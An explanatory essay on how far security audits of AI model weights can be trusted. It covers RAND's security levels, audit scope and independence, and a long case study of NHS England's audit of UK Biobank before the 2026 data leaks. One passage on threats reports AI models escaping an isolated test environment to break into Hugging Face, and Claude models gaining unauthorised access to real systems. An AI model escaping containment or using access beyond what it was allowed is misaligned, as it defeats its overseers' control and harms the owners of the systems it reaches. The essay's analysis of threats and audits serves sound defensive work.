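# Security audits of AI model weights: what their scope and independence allow them to certify

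## Model weights, the threats to them, and what an audit is

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A security audit of model weights examines how well a company protects them. Governments, insurers and customers have reason to care about this protection, but they can seldom check it themselves because the details of good security are also confidential. An auditor checks on their behalf and reports the findings. The report's value depends on how much the auditor could examine, whether any of the evidence came from a source other than the company, and whom the auditor answers to.

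### Weights and copies

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fixed design (the architecture) and a very large set of numbers (the weights) that the design combines with whatever a user types. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good, and the trained weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) by RAND's estimate. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs computers to run the model on,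 as well as the architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights themselves.

Theft of this kind leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it. The owner also cannot undo it, because the stolen file is on someone else's machine and can be copied again. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that the thief can also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies when it sells access. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. An investigator can later work out how a model was copied but cannot reverse the leak, so nearly all the value of a security audit lies in what it finds before a theft.

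The size of the weights helps defenders. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, and monitoring can catch someone moving that much data out of a building or across a network. The architecture is harder to protect this way because an engineer can memorize it. Most people who work with the weights also don't need to read the raw file, so a company can give them a restricted interface instead.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes guarding particular copies pointless. When weights are kept private, a competitor can still reproduce much of what a model does without access to the file, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the view of three US agencies that six China-based firms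 had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND counts distillation among the attacks a developer should defend against, but an auditor who inspects only where the weights are stored will learn nothing about it.

### Who might take them

RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device costs $180. Strong defenses against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another, because each group can give an attacker access to the weights on its own.

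Model weights are at risk from insiders as well as from outsiders such as criminal gangs and industrial spies. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, including senior security staff at leading AI companies, disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An employee may be disgruntled, take a bribe, or have applied for the job in order to steal the weights, and an outsider using an employee's password is hard to tell apart from that employee. Contractors add to the number of people with access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but someone trying to steal weights could also try to exploit a contractor's legitimate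 access.

States are the hardest attackers to plan for. Probably only a state or a group of similar strength could use eight of the 38 attack methods. Such attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security interviewees RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A company's statement that it knows of no theft is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

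AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, are a recent addition to the list of threats. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested in what it called "a highly isolated environment" had escaped, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment let them onto the internet. Neither account mentions any copying of weights, but an agent working inside a developer already has access to machines that an outside hacker spends months trying to reach. RAND's 2024 categories were based on people and institutions, and such an agent fits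 them awkwardly because it has an insider's position and some of the skills of a professional intruder.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each by the attacker that a system at that level should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who fire off untargeted attacks at everyone.
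- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top nations can run more than a hundred a year.
- **SL5:** the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

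RAND says that a system at one of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but only that one could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system. RAND revised the document once, in June 2024, to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and extend an appendix on methods of attack, and the levels have not changed since.

RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the controls it considered the minimum needed to meet that level. The SL3 list requires two independent layers of security, the SL4 list four and the SL5 list eight. An auditor can check whether the controls exist, but has to judge whether they would stop a criminal syndicate. RAND called that judgement challenging and even controversial, and it did not offer its benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels.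 Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state operation. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a statement that a company "meets SL2" does not mean it is protected against them.

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 impossible to achieve with what was then available. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's undated page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practices of leading AI organisations fall short of SL5.

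The leading developers' security levels are known only second-hand. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities. Neither company named a level in the replies ProtoThema reported. Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the industry's position broadly equivalent to SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that the companies do not state their levels publicly, and guesses that most were finishing SL2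 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a little SL4 work at the most advanced companies.

SL3, or slightly less, is thus the best available guess, but it is not an audit result. The retellings of the Financial Times story don't identify who made the assessments or which systems they covered, and at least one has changed the rating. The summary at the top of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) simply puts both companies "below" Level 3.

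Another weakness of a scale based on types of attacker is that attackers improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is right, controls that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang now, and a company could drop to a lower level on the scale even if its controls stayed the same.

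### What an audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Assurance is the degree of confidence in a claim that the evidence supports. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, hired hackers carry out an evaluation when they time how long they need to reach a dummy set of weights. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a requirement and reports whether the company met it.

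In certification, an outside body decides that a product or organisation meets a published standard and issues a certificate, usually for a fixed term. An attestation is a formal statement that some requirement has been met, and how much it can be relied on depends on who signs it. An accountant may attest to a company's figures, but a company may also attest to its own security, in which case the reader has only the company's word.

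Audits are classified by the relationship between the auditor and the audited body. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract with the audited body or some other stake in it, as when a customer inspects a supplier. NHS England's 2025 audit of UK Biobank, a research body that receives patient data from NHS England, was a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside both the audited body and its contractual partners.

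An audit of a restaurant's refrigerators, for example, is first-party when the head chef does it, second-party when a hotel that buys banquets from the restaurant sends someone, and third-party when an independent inspection firm does it. If the firm's inspector talks to the chef, reads the temperature log and reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the food was too warm, she is giving what accountants call limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, she would have to do more, such as putting her own thermometer in each refrigerator on days she chooses and comparing the readings with the log. She could then state positively that the restaurant kept its food cold enough, though not with certainty, since a refrigerator may fail on a day when she is not there. Both reports may be honest and competent, but a diner who sees only "independently inspected" on the door cannot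 tell which one the restaurant received.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers. These grade how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike RAND's levels, which grade the defences.

### From claim to follow-up

Every type of audit follows the same steps. It starts with a claim, such as a hypothetical developer's claim that only authorised staff can access the weights of its best model. The auditor and the developer then agree on the scope, which is the set of systems, organisations, period, controls and threats that the audit will cover. In this example, the audit covers the servers that run the model for customers, from January to March. The next step is to set the criteria the auditor will use to judge those servers, such as the access controls in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Without criteria, the auditor could describe the servers but not say whether anything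 was wrong with them.

Then the auditor gathers evidence. She compares the list of authorised staff with the logs and tries some accounts herself. She finds that two contractors who left in January could still log in a month later. This is a nonconformity, a failure of practice or documents to meet the criteria. Her opinion, the overall judgement that most readers will see, states that the controls on the customer-facing servers met the criteria during the period, apart from those two accounts. In June she follows up and confirms that the developer has closed them. By then, her opinion about the winter will have started to go out of date, because AI companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

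The developer then announces that independent auditors have confirmed the security of its model weights. The auditor's opinion was correct, but it did not cover another group of servers, where the company's researchers keep a second copy of the weights that several hundred people can read. RAND describes this as a way for an otherwise well-defended company to lose its weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The auditor did not make this error, but the announcement could lead any reader to make it, and a reader who never sees the audit's scope has no way to find out about the second copy.

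## NHS England's 2025 audit of UK Biobank and the exposures reported later

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds the health records, genetic sequences, scans and questionnaire answers of 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. Approved researchers anywhere in the world can study this data in de-identified form, with a code replacing each volunteer's name, address and NHS number. Once a copy of the data leaks, nobody can recall it, and the same is true of model weights.

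Much of UK Biobank's health information comes from NHS England, which runs the health service in England. In March 2025 NHS England audited UK Biobank and rated the risk "Low". Thirteen months later, sellers on a Chinese shopping website were offering UK Biobank data. The auditors had examined only a small part of the arrangement, and some of what went wrong happened after the audit, so the listings do not by themselves show that the audit failed.

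### How the auditors worked

NHS data-sharing audits go back to the Partridge Review of 2014, an inquiry into the release of patient data to outside organisations by the NHS Information Centre, a predecessor body. Recipients now sign a framework contract, which sets their general duties, and a data sharing agreement, which lists the datasets they may receive and how they may use them. UK Biobank's agreement covered 21 datasets, including hospital admissions, cancer registrations, deaths and mental health care. In *Data Sharing Remote Audit: UK Biobank* (2025), NHS England classed all 21 as identifiable and 19 as sensitive.

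From 17 to 25 March 2025, the auditors assessed UK Biobank against the two contracts and its own policies. NHS England called it a "Focused" audit. It covered seven areas, including access control, risk management and data destruction, but the auditors concentrated on sublicensing. A sublicensee is an organisation, such as a university or hospital, that receives NHS data from UK Biobank instead of from NHS England. The auditors interviewed people by video and recorded one restriction, "limited visibility of physical controls", such as locks and server rooms.

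To examine sublicensing, the auditors drew a random sample of 25 sublicensees from what NHS England describes as a complete list, supplied by UK Biobank. They made sure the sample included, among others, foreign organisations, organisations that had downloaded NHS data onto their own systems, and organisations whose projects had ended. For each of the 25, UK Biobank then provided the signed agreement, the application, the latest annual report, the record of approval and, for closed projects, confirmation that the sublicensee had destroyed the data.

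According to the files, all 25 projects fitted the purposes in the data sharing agreement and had gone through UK Biobank's approval process. Six sublicensees had not completed their latest annual report, but UK Biobank explained each case in a statement and the auditors accepted all six as compliant. Six of the 25 worked in countries whose data protection the UK has not formally recognised as adequate (Australia, China, India, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates). UK Biobank had written a risk assessment for each country and added the standard protective clauses to each contract.

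This is decent evidence that UK Biobank ran its approvals as it claimed to, but much weaker evidence about the sublicensees. An auditor can establish from a hospital's contract that the right person signed it, that it names the right project and that it forbids sharing the data, but not whether the hospital obeys it. The method that NHS England published includes no contact with any of the 25 sublicensees and no attempt to take a file out of UK Biobank's systems. It also includes no check of the list against another source, so an organisation missing from the list could not have entered the sample.

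For two other points, the auditors relied only on statements from the audited bodies. UK Biobank "confirmed" that it used the datasets solely for the agreed purposes. UK Biobank and the Nuffield Department of Population Health at the University of Oxford, which stores the main copy of the data, also "confirmed" where they and their contractors kept it. The permitted territory for UK Biobank itself was "Worldwide", so it could hardly have broken the rule on location.

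### Two nonconformities and a "Low" rating

The auditors found two nonconformities with the framework contract. The contract requires recipients to tell NHS England immediately about any security incident or data breach, but this duty was missing from the documents of UK Biobank and the Oxford department. When data is due for destruction, recipients must also destroy it permanently and give NHS England a record that it can audit. UK Biobank's own destruction process was adequate, but when a sublicensee reported that it had destroyed its copy, UK Biobank did not require it to confirm the method or send evidence of the process and the storage locations.

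NHS England also made three suggestions that it did not intend to follow up. It suggested that UK Biobank add details of its data sharing agreements to its asset register, to keep track of when they expire, and that the Oxford department adopt a policy for managing its policies and another for dormant user accounts. UK Biobank was to draw up a plan for correcting the two nonconformities, and NHS England would check that it had carried out the plan.

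NHS England gives an overall rating of critical, high, medium or low. It based UK Biobank's "Low" on the evidence presented during the audit and the type of data shared, and explained that the rating represents a deviation from the terms of the contracts. The rating therefore doesn't estimate how likely the data is to leak. A recipient could get the same "Low" by keeping every clause of a contract that lacked an important control.

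The document is also what NHS England calls an exception report, in which auditors describe the departures they found and mostly leave out whatever satisfied them. If the report doesn't mention a control, readers can't tell whether the auditors tested it and were satisfied, heard about it in an interview, or never considered it.

NHS England warned that the auditors had worked from a sample, that other nonconformities might exist, and that the auditors could not observe by video some controls they would normally assess on site. It had prepared the report for its own purposes and accepted no liability to anyone who relied on it. UK Biobank and the Oxford department reviewed the text and confirmed that it was accurate.

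### Copies on other people's computers

UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012 and let them download copies for the next twelve years. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, usually for three years, promising to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened the Research Analysis Platform, an online workspace for researchers, mainly because whole-genome sequences were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default and stopped most downloads, but existing projects could keep their copies until their contracts ran out.

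The fullest account of these copies comes from an Oversight Committee that UK Biobank's board set up after the listings of April 2026. UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report that June. It contains several counts that are easy to confuse:

| Who or what | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads | more than 4,000 | 2012 to mid-2024 |
| Projects under way and still holding downloads | about 3,000, later about 1,200 | mid-2024, then April 2026 |
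| Institutions allowed to download | about 1,500 | before August 2024 |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion | about 700 | contracts already expired |
| Institutions with exemptions from the download ban | about 200 | after the platform became the default |
| Listings that UK Biobank reviewed on the shopping website | over 160, from about 100 sellers | April 2026, most offering no participant data |
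| Listings that appeared to offer participant data | 3 | April 2026 |

None of these figures is a count of leaks. A project may involve several institutions, each of which may run several projects. An institution that has not confirmed deletion may have deleted its copy years ago, or may still have it on a forgotten shared drive. The committee also mentioned institutions that may have taken participant data off the platform despite the ban, but did not say how many.

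Researchers carelessly made some copies public. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and those who posted it on GitHub, a website for sharing software, sometimes posted participant data along with it. Anyone could then copy the data without UK Biobank's knowledge. The committee said GitHub was by far the largest of the public sites involved, but did not report how many files had appeared there or how many volunteers they covered. medConfidential (2026), an advocacy group for the privacy of medical records, wrote in March 2026 that UK Biobank had admitted losing control of its dataset. According to the group, UK Biobank had no effective way to contact the researchers who had published patient-level data, so it had resorted to "many legal takedown requests" to the companies hosting the files.

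The harm a de-identified file can do depends on whether someone can identify the people in it. The Guardian tried to do this in March 2026 with a volunteer who cooperated. UK Biobank's committee emphasized that cooperation, writing that in 14 years UK Biobank had not become aware of anyone identifying a participant without the participant's help. This is a reasonable point, because a stranger would usually know less about the volunteer than the volunteer does, but a stranger who succeeded would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee conceded that a motivated person could identify someone by combining the data with other public information, though not easily, and it recommended outside research into the risk because hard evidence was lacking. It also raised the possibility that someone might prompt an AI model trained on participant data to reproduce that data, in which case the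 model's weights would need protecting as another copy of the data.

### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Alibaba Group. UK Biobank had paid for monitoring of the internet and the dark web and had other controls meant to detect exposed data, but none had picked up the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email.

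Most of the listings that staff then examined offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer data on individual participants. UK Biobank gives each project its own set of participant codes, so it could tell which project had received the data by comparing the codes in the sellers' material with its records.

The first listing described records for all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The researcher in charge there reported that a postgraduate outside the project had logged in with a colleague's account and exported the data. The explanation for the listing that led to Tongji Hospital was similar, but involved a temporary employee instead of a postgraduate.

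In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher approached the seller, examined the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not his project's data. UK Biobank asked for a copy and traced it to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's codes got into the listing. On 25 April a second anonymous informant sent a sample dataset and alleged that a Chinese training company, MUMDATA, was misusing UK Biobank data. Staff could not conclusively link the sample to any project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

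Alibaba removed the listings after the British government intervened, and began to search automatically for new ones. UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April and barred the hospitals linked to the three listings. It believes that nobody bought any data, which may well be true, but the evidence is thin. Xianyu carries advertisements and does not deliver files, so a seller would send the data another way, and some of the listings mentioned an online storage service. UK Biobank's own contractor obtained an extract of participant data through one listing, and the Beijing researcher evidently obtained a dataset through another, so at least some of the sellers were willing to give data to people who asked.

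### Which weaknesses existed in March 2025

NHS England's auditors noticed that UK Biobank accepted a sublicensee's word that it had destroyed the data. They described this as a gap in a documentation process and did not report how many sublicensees still owed a confirmation. The committee later put the number at about 700 institutions, which indicates how much depended on that process. That figure does not show how many confirmations were missing in March 2025, because by the committee's numbers roughly 1,800 projects ended between mid-2024 and April 2026, and some of the missing confirmations must have fallen due after the auditors had finished.

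The auditors' other nonconformity, about reporting incidents to NHS England, also became relevant. UK Biobank told the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on 17 April 2026, three days after the tip-off, and told ministers on 20 April. UK Biobank's committee gave dates for these reports and for those to the charity regulator, a research ethics committee and the Human Tissue Authority. The committee recorded that UK Biobank had also informed NHS England but gave no date, so it is unclear whether UK Biobank did so immediately, as required.

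The audit report does not mention the most serious weakness that already existed, which was that the platform had no output check, or airlock, to inspect every file before it left. UK Biobank had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, so researchers could not take them out directly. But researchers had to be able to download their own results, such as charts and summary tables, and the platform did not automatically check that these files really were results. A researcher could alter a table of participant data, save it as a result and download it. Training and contract terms forbade this. The platform provider watched for unusual downloads and sent alerts, but only after they had happened.

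UK Biobank knew about the gap at the time. An outside consultancy began work on an outline specification for an automated output check in March 2025, the month of the audit. NHS England also learned of the gap, and at some point in 2025 it agreed with UK Biobank and the government that researchers should not get GP records through the platform until a check was in place. Hospital and mental health records stayed on the platform in the meantime. Before the listings came to light, UK Biobank was consulting suppliers about the system, which it described to them as a further security improvement that would also help UK Biobank win certification from the NHS.

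It is unclear why the audit report does not mention the missing output check. If the data sharing agreement did not require one, the auditors could not have counted its absence as a nonconformity, however much it mattered. They may also have considered it outside the scope of a review that concentrated on sublicensing paperwork. In either case, one part of NHS England was making new data conditional on the check while another published a "Low" rating that did not refer to it.

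The downloaded copies also existed in March 2025. The auditors knew about them, because they made sure that their sample included sublicensees who had downloaded data. Sublicensees could hold these copies without breaking any rule while the contract was running, and the published findings do not cover how well they protected the data. The committee did not date the uploads to GitHub, so its report does not show how many of them an auditor could have found that spring.

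The Guardian's test and the Xianyu listings came a year or more after the audit, so the auditors could not have found the listings. The committee did not establish when the sellers took the data. The platform provider had supplied activity logs going back to mid-2024, which might show whether any of the exports took place before the audit, but UK Biobank had only begun to review them when the committee reported.

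### The Oversight Committee's inquiry

On 24 April 2026 the board agreed to set up a review, and on 1 June it approved the finished report. Under wide terms of reference, the committee was to examine the direct and indirect causes of the incident and UK Biobank's response to it, comment on whether the organisation's infrastructure, systems, culture and personnel were fit for purpose, and recommend improvements. Its powers were narrower. It could hire experts and call UK Biobank's staff, executives and advisers to give evidence, but it could only ask others, including the Chinese hospitals, for their views.

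In a letter to participants, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, described the committee as made up of trustees "as well as external experts" (Collins, 2026). All five members already held posts on UK Biobank committees. The chair, Bernard Taylor, also chaired the audit and risk committee and the information governance committee. Michael Ferguson chaired the access committee, which oversees the approval of researchers, and Nicola Perrin chaired the ethics advisory committee. The other two, Anthony Finkelstein and Adrian Smith, were external members of the information governance committee. Several members were therefore reviewing arrangements that their own committees had overseen. The secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, Jonathan Sellors, whom the committee also interviewed as a member of the executive team. The independent risk expert, whom the report does not name, advised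 the committee and wrote a commentary of about two pages.

Taylor and Ferguson, with the risk expert present, interviewed seven executives and two volunteers, all on 6 May. UK Biobank's head of participant engagement had chosen the volunteers. The committee found that the executives had been too slow to tell both the board and the participants about the incident. It could establish both points well from UK Biobank's own records. It also published the unflattering figures on old downloads, which are missing from NHS England's audit report.

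The committee had much less evidence about how the data got out. It called the investigation "forensic and thorough" in its summary, but warned further on that its account was "heavily reliant" on assurances from the institutions and lead researchers involved, which it had little chance to verify. UK Biobank could match participant codes without anyone's cooperation, so the matches are solid evidence of which project received the data, but they don't show who took it or from where. For that, the committee relied on the word of researchers at the hospitals concerned, who had good reason to blame an unregistered student or a temporary worker.

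The difference matters because an output check would stop altered data from being exported from the platform but would do nothing about data already on a hospital's computer. The committee said that in all three cases someone had altered participant data on the platform and then exported it. It concluded that once an output check was in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". But the project at the Second Xiangya Hospital had been running for several years and had also downloaded data before the ban, so its data could in principle have come from the older copy. No one has explained what happened in the Beijing case.

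The committee postponed part of its brief and planned a separate review of UK Biobank's culture and its executives' skills. It recommended an outside security review, a review of how researchers get access, and an audit of whether institutions had deleted their downloads. The Material Transfer Agreement already gave UK Biobank the right to carry out that audit. The nine recommendations are sensible, but most call for the work needed to find out how exposed the data is.

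### medConfidential's criticism and the replies

medConfidential had raised the main technical point before the listings came to light. UK Biobank presented its platform as a secure environment for research. In medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), dated March, the group objected that the platform seemed to have no output checking, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes, a widely used British framework for research access to data. The framework asks whether the data, the projects, the people, the settings and the outputs are each safe. The committee later confirmed that there was no output check. It also set out how UK Biobank applied the framework, and for outputs this meant reviewing researchers' publications. Such a review can catch a paper that reveals too much, but it won't catch a file that somebody downloads and never publishes.

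The group's claim about independent assessment also holds up, despite NHS England's audit a year earlier. The auditors came from an outside body, but they assessed UK Biobank against contracts and its own policies, and did not report testing the platform against the Five Safes or any other security standard.

medConfidential also pressed the board on what it had known and when, and asked how the assurances that the board received before 2026 could have been true. After the Oversight Committee reported, medConfidential (2026) went further: "It has all leaked", it wrote, and the committee had failed to say so. The public evidence does not go that far. One seller did advertise the records of all 500,000 participants, but what UK Biobank saw was a set of screenshots with a subset of the data. Nor can the committee's report rule the claim out, since nobody knows how many of the older copies survive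 or who has them.

UK Biobank's public position changed between 2024 and 2026. *A message to our participants* (2024), which it wrote five months before the audit, answered a critical Guardian story by pointing to UK Biobank's "strict procedures". The message listed vetting, binding agreements, annual reports and the new platform, on which researchers would "no longer download" the data. These were largely the controls whose paperwork NHS England later sampled. In June 2026 UK Biobank apologised, accepted all nine recommendations and promised to release no newly linked health records until the new security measures were in place. It still described the incident as a breach of its policy by researchers.

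Ministers responded similarly. In a Commons statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026), the minister Ian Murray called the affair an "unacceptable abuse of the UK Biobank charity's data" and promised new guidance on the control of research data. In July the government issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how publicly funded holders of genomic data should decide who gets access, including applicants from abroad. NHS England responded mainly by setting conditions. The platform could not reopen until NHS England and the other suppliers of health records were satisfied with its security. NHS England was also due to assess the platform for formal accreditation by the end of 2027.

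Researchers were more sympathetic. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, one argued that no use of data is free of risk and that being open about failures is essential to rebuilding trust. Most volunteers seem to have agreed, or at least not to have objected strongly enough to withdraw. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

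### Reopening the platform

UK Biobank planned to let researchers back onto its platform from September 2026. According to its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date would depend on outside experts confirming that the platform was secure and on approval from the bodies that supply health records. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that they could not export results at first, that staff would begin checking outputs by hand later in the year, and that an automated system would follow by early 2027. The Oversight Committee had reported an estimate that checking everything by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, which helps explain why UK Biobank had been waiting for an automated system.

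The platform was still closed at the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that on 22 October Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed the platform met security requirements. Approval from the government and from the bodies that control the health data was still pending. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists some of the new controls, including manual output checks, two-factor login and a 15-minute limit on inactive sessions. Neither article names the security company, the standard it applied or the tests it ran. Judging from these accounts, the result is much like NHS England's "Low", in that both are favourable conclusions from real outside examinations whose scope the public cannot judge.

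By December UK Biobank was preparing researchers for a return. In *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for an event on 16 December, the University of Manchester promised its researchers an update on the "staged reopening". The Information Commissioner's Office had opened two lines of inquiry in April, one into the incident and one into whether a third party had committed a criminal offence by taking the data. It was still asking questions in both when the Oversight Committee reported.

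The older downloads remain the harder problem, because a security review of the platform does not cover them. UK Biobank made deletion a condition of return and began asking a senior contact at each institution to confirm it for every finished project. Collins reported in the autumn that most researchers had complied, and that some remained barred because they had not removed participant data from private code repositories. Barring researchers gives institutions a stronger reason to reply, but the replies still come from the people who hold the copies. Unless UK Biobank audits the deletions, as its committee recommended, it will know little more about what is on those people's computers than it did when NHS England's auditors raised the matter in 2025.

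## How the scope of an audit is set and what it leaves out

Before an audit begins, the audited organisation usually has a large say in what it will cover. For example, Croydon council in London asked the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars to audit its housing computer systems. *Housing management systems audit 2024 2025* (2025) includes a notice that the firm agreed the scope with the council and could base its findings only on the information it received. This was not improper, since the council was both the customer and the main reader. Outsiders who rely on an audit of model weights are in a worse position because they had no part in setting the scope and may never see it.

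### Six choices

A scope for model weights comes down to six choices: which assets, which systems, which organisations, which period, which controls and which attacker.

The company usually decides which assets an audit covers, because it supplies the inventory. An inventory of released models would leave out checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, tells auditors to obtain a complete list of the models that a company developed or modified during the audit period and compare it with training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. A model missing from the list should still appear in the logs. NHS England's published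 method included no comparable check on UK Biobank's list of sublicensees.

The company also proposes which systems to audit, although the auditor can object. The servers that run a model for customers are the obvious candidates, since customers ask about them. An audit limited to those servers leaves out the research computers, where staff often need freer access.

Contracts largely determine which organisations an auditor can examine, because an auditor has no right to inspect a supplier that hasn't agreed to it. This limit affected NHS England's audit of Cambridge University Hospitals and the University of Cambridge. The data sharing agreement named Amazon Web Services as the data's storage provider, under a contract with another firm, iPLATO. The auditors received Amazon's standard terms of service as evidence, were told that Amazon does not offer bespoke agreements, and recorded a nonconformity.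 The standard terms list Amazon's promises to all its customers but don't show how the storage for this data had been set up. Many AI developers also rent computers from cloud companies, and an audit that covers only the developer's own staff and software leaves the cloud company's part unverified.

Whoever commissions the audit normally sets the period it covers, often for a practical reason such as the date a contract or an earlier report expires. A short, recent period is a poor choice for anything that can be copied, though it suits many other audits, where old failures matter less once someone has corrected them. If someone copied the weights a year before the period began, the copy still works, and the auditor will find no trace of the theft in logs from the period. RAND found that state attackers usually stay inside a network for years, so a three-month period would cover only a small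 part of a typical state intrusion.

The choice of controls often starts from a standard menu. NHS England, in a routine audit of the health analytics company Beamtree, worked through headings that included information transfer, access control and risk management. A heading can be in scope while the control that matters is missing from it, and a control can sound more relevant than it is. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that developers sign their weights and validate them before deployment. A digital signature lets a developer detect that someone has altered the file. It does nothing to stop a thief from reading the file, so an auditor could confirm this control at every developer in the world and learn nothing about theft. (The guidelines do mention model theft elsewhere, as a threat to the interfaces through which customers reach a model.)

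The scope of an audit often doesn't specify which attacker the weights should be protected against. For example, an auditor may confirm that every engineer logs in with a hardware key, which is good evidence of protection against stolen passwords but almost none of protection against a bribed engineer who already has a key. RAND's security levels at least require an attacker to be specified. When the scope doesn't specify one, readers make their own assumptions, and a minister who reads that the weights are "secure" is likely to assume a more capable attacker than the auditor did.

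### SOC 2: the company describes the system

SOC 2 reports are far more common than any audit designed for model weights. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 for companies that provide services to other companies. State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), a trade commentary, lists SOC 2's advantages over a company's own statement. The AICPA writes the criteria, a licensed accounting firm does the work, other accountants review that firm, and the customer gets a report that gives the scope, the period, the procedures and any exceptions. Despite these strengths, the company being audited still makes most of the decisions about scope.

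Under the AICPA's rules, the company's management writes a description of its system, covering the service, the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind it, and the company's commitments to customers. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls in it are suitable. The auditor may object if the description omits or distorts something its intended readers need. But those readers are mainly customers who want to know whether their own data is safe, so management can reasonably leave out a research cluster that never touches customer data. The theft of weights from that cluster would hurt the company and perhaps the public, but the description isn't written for either of them.

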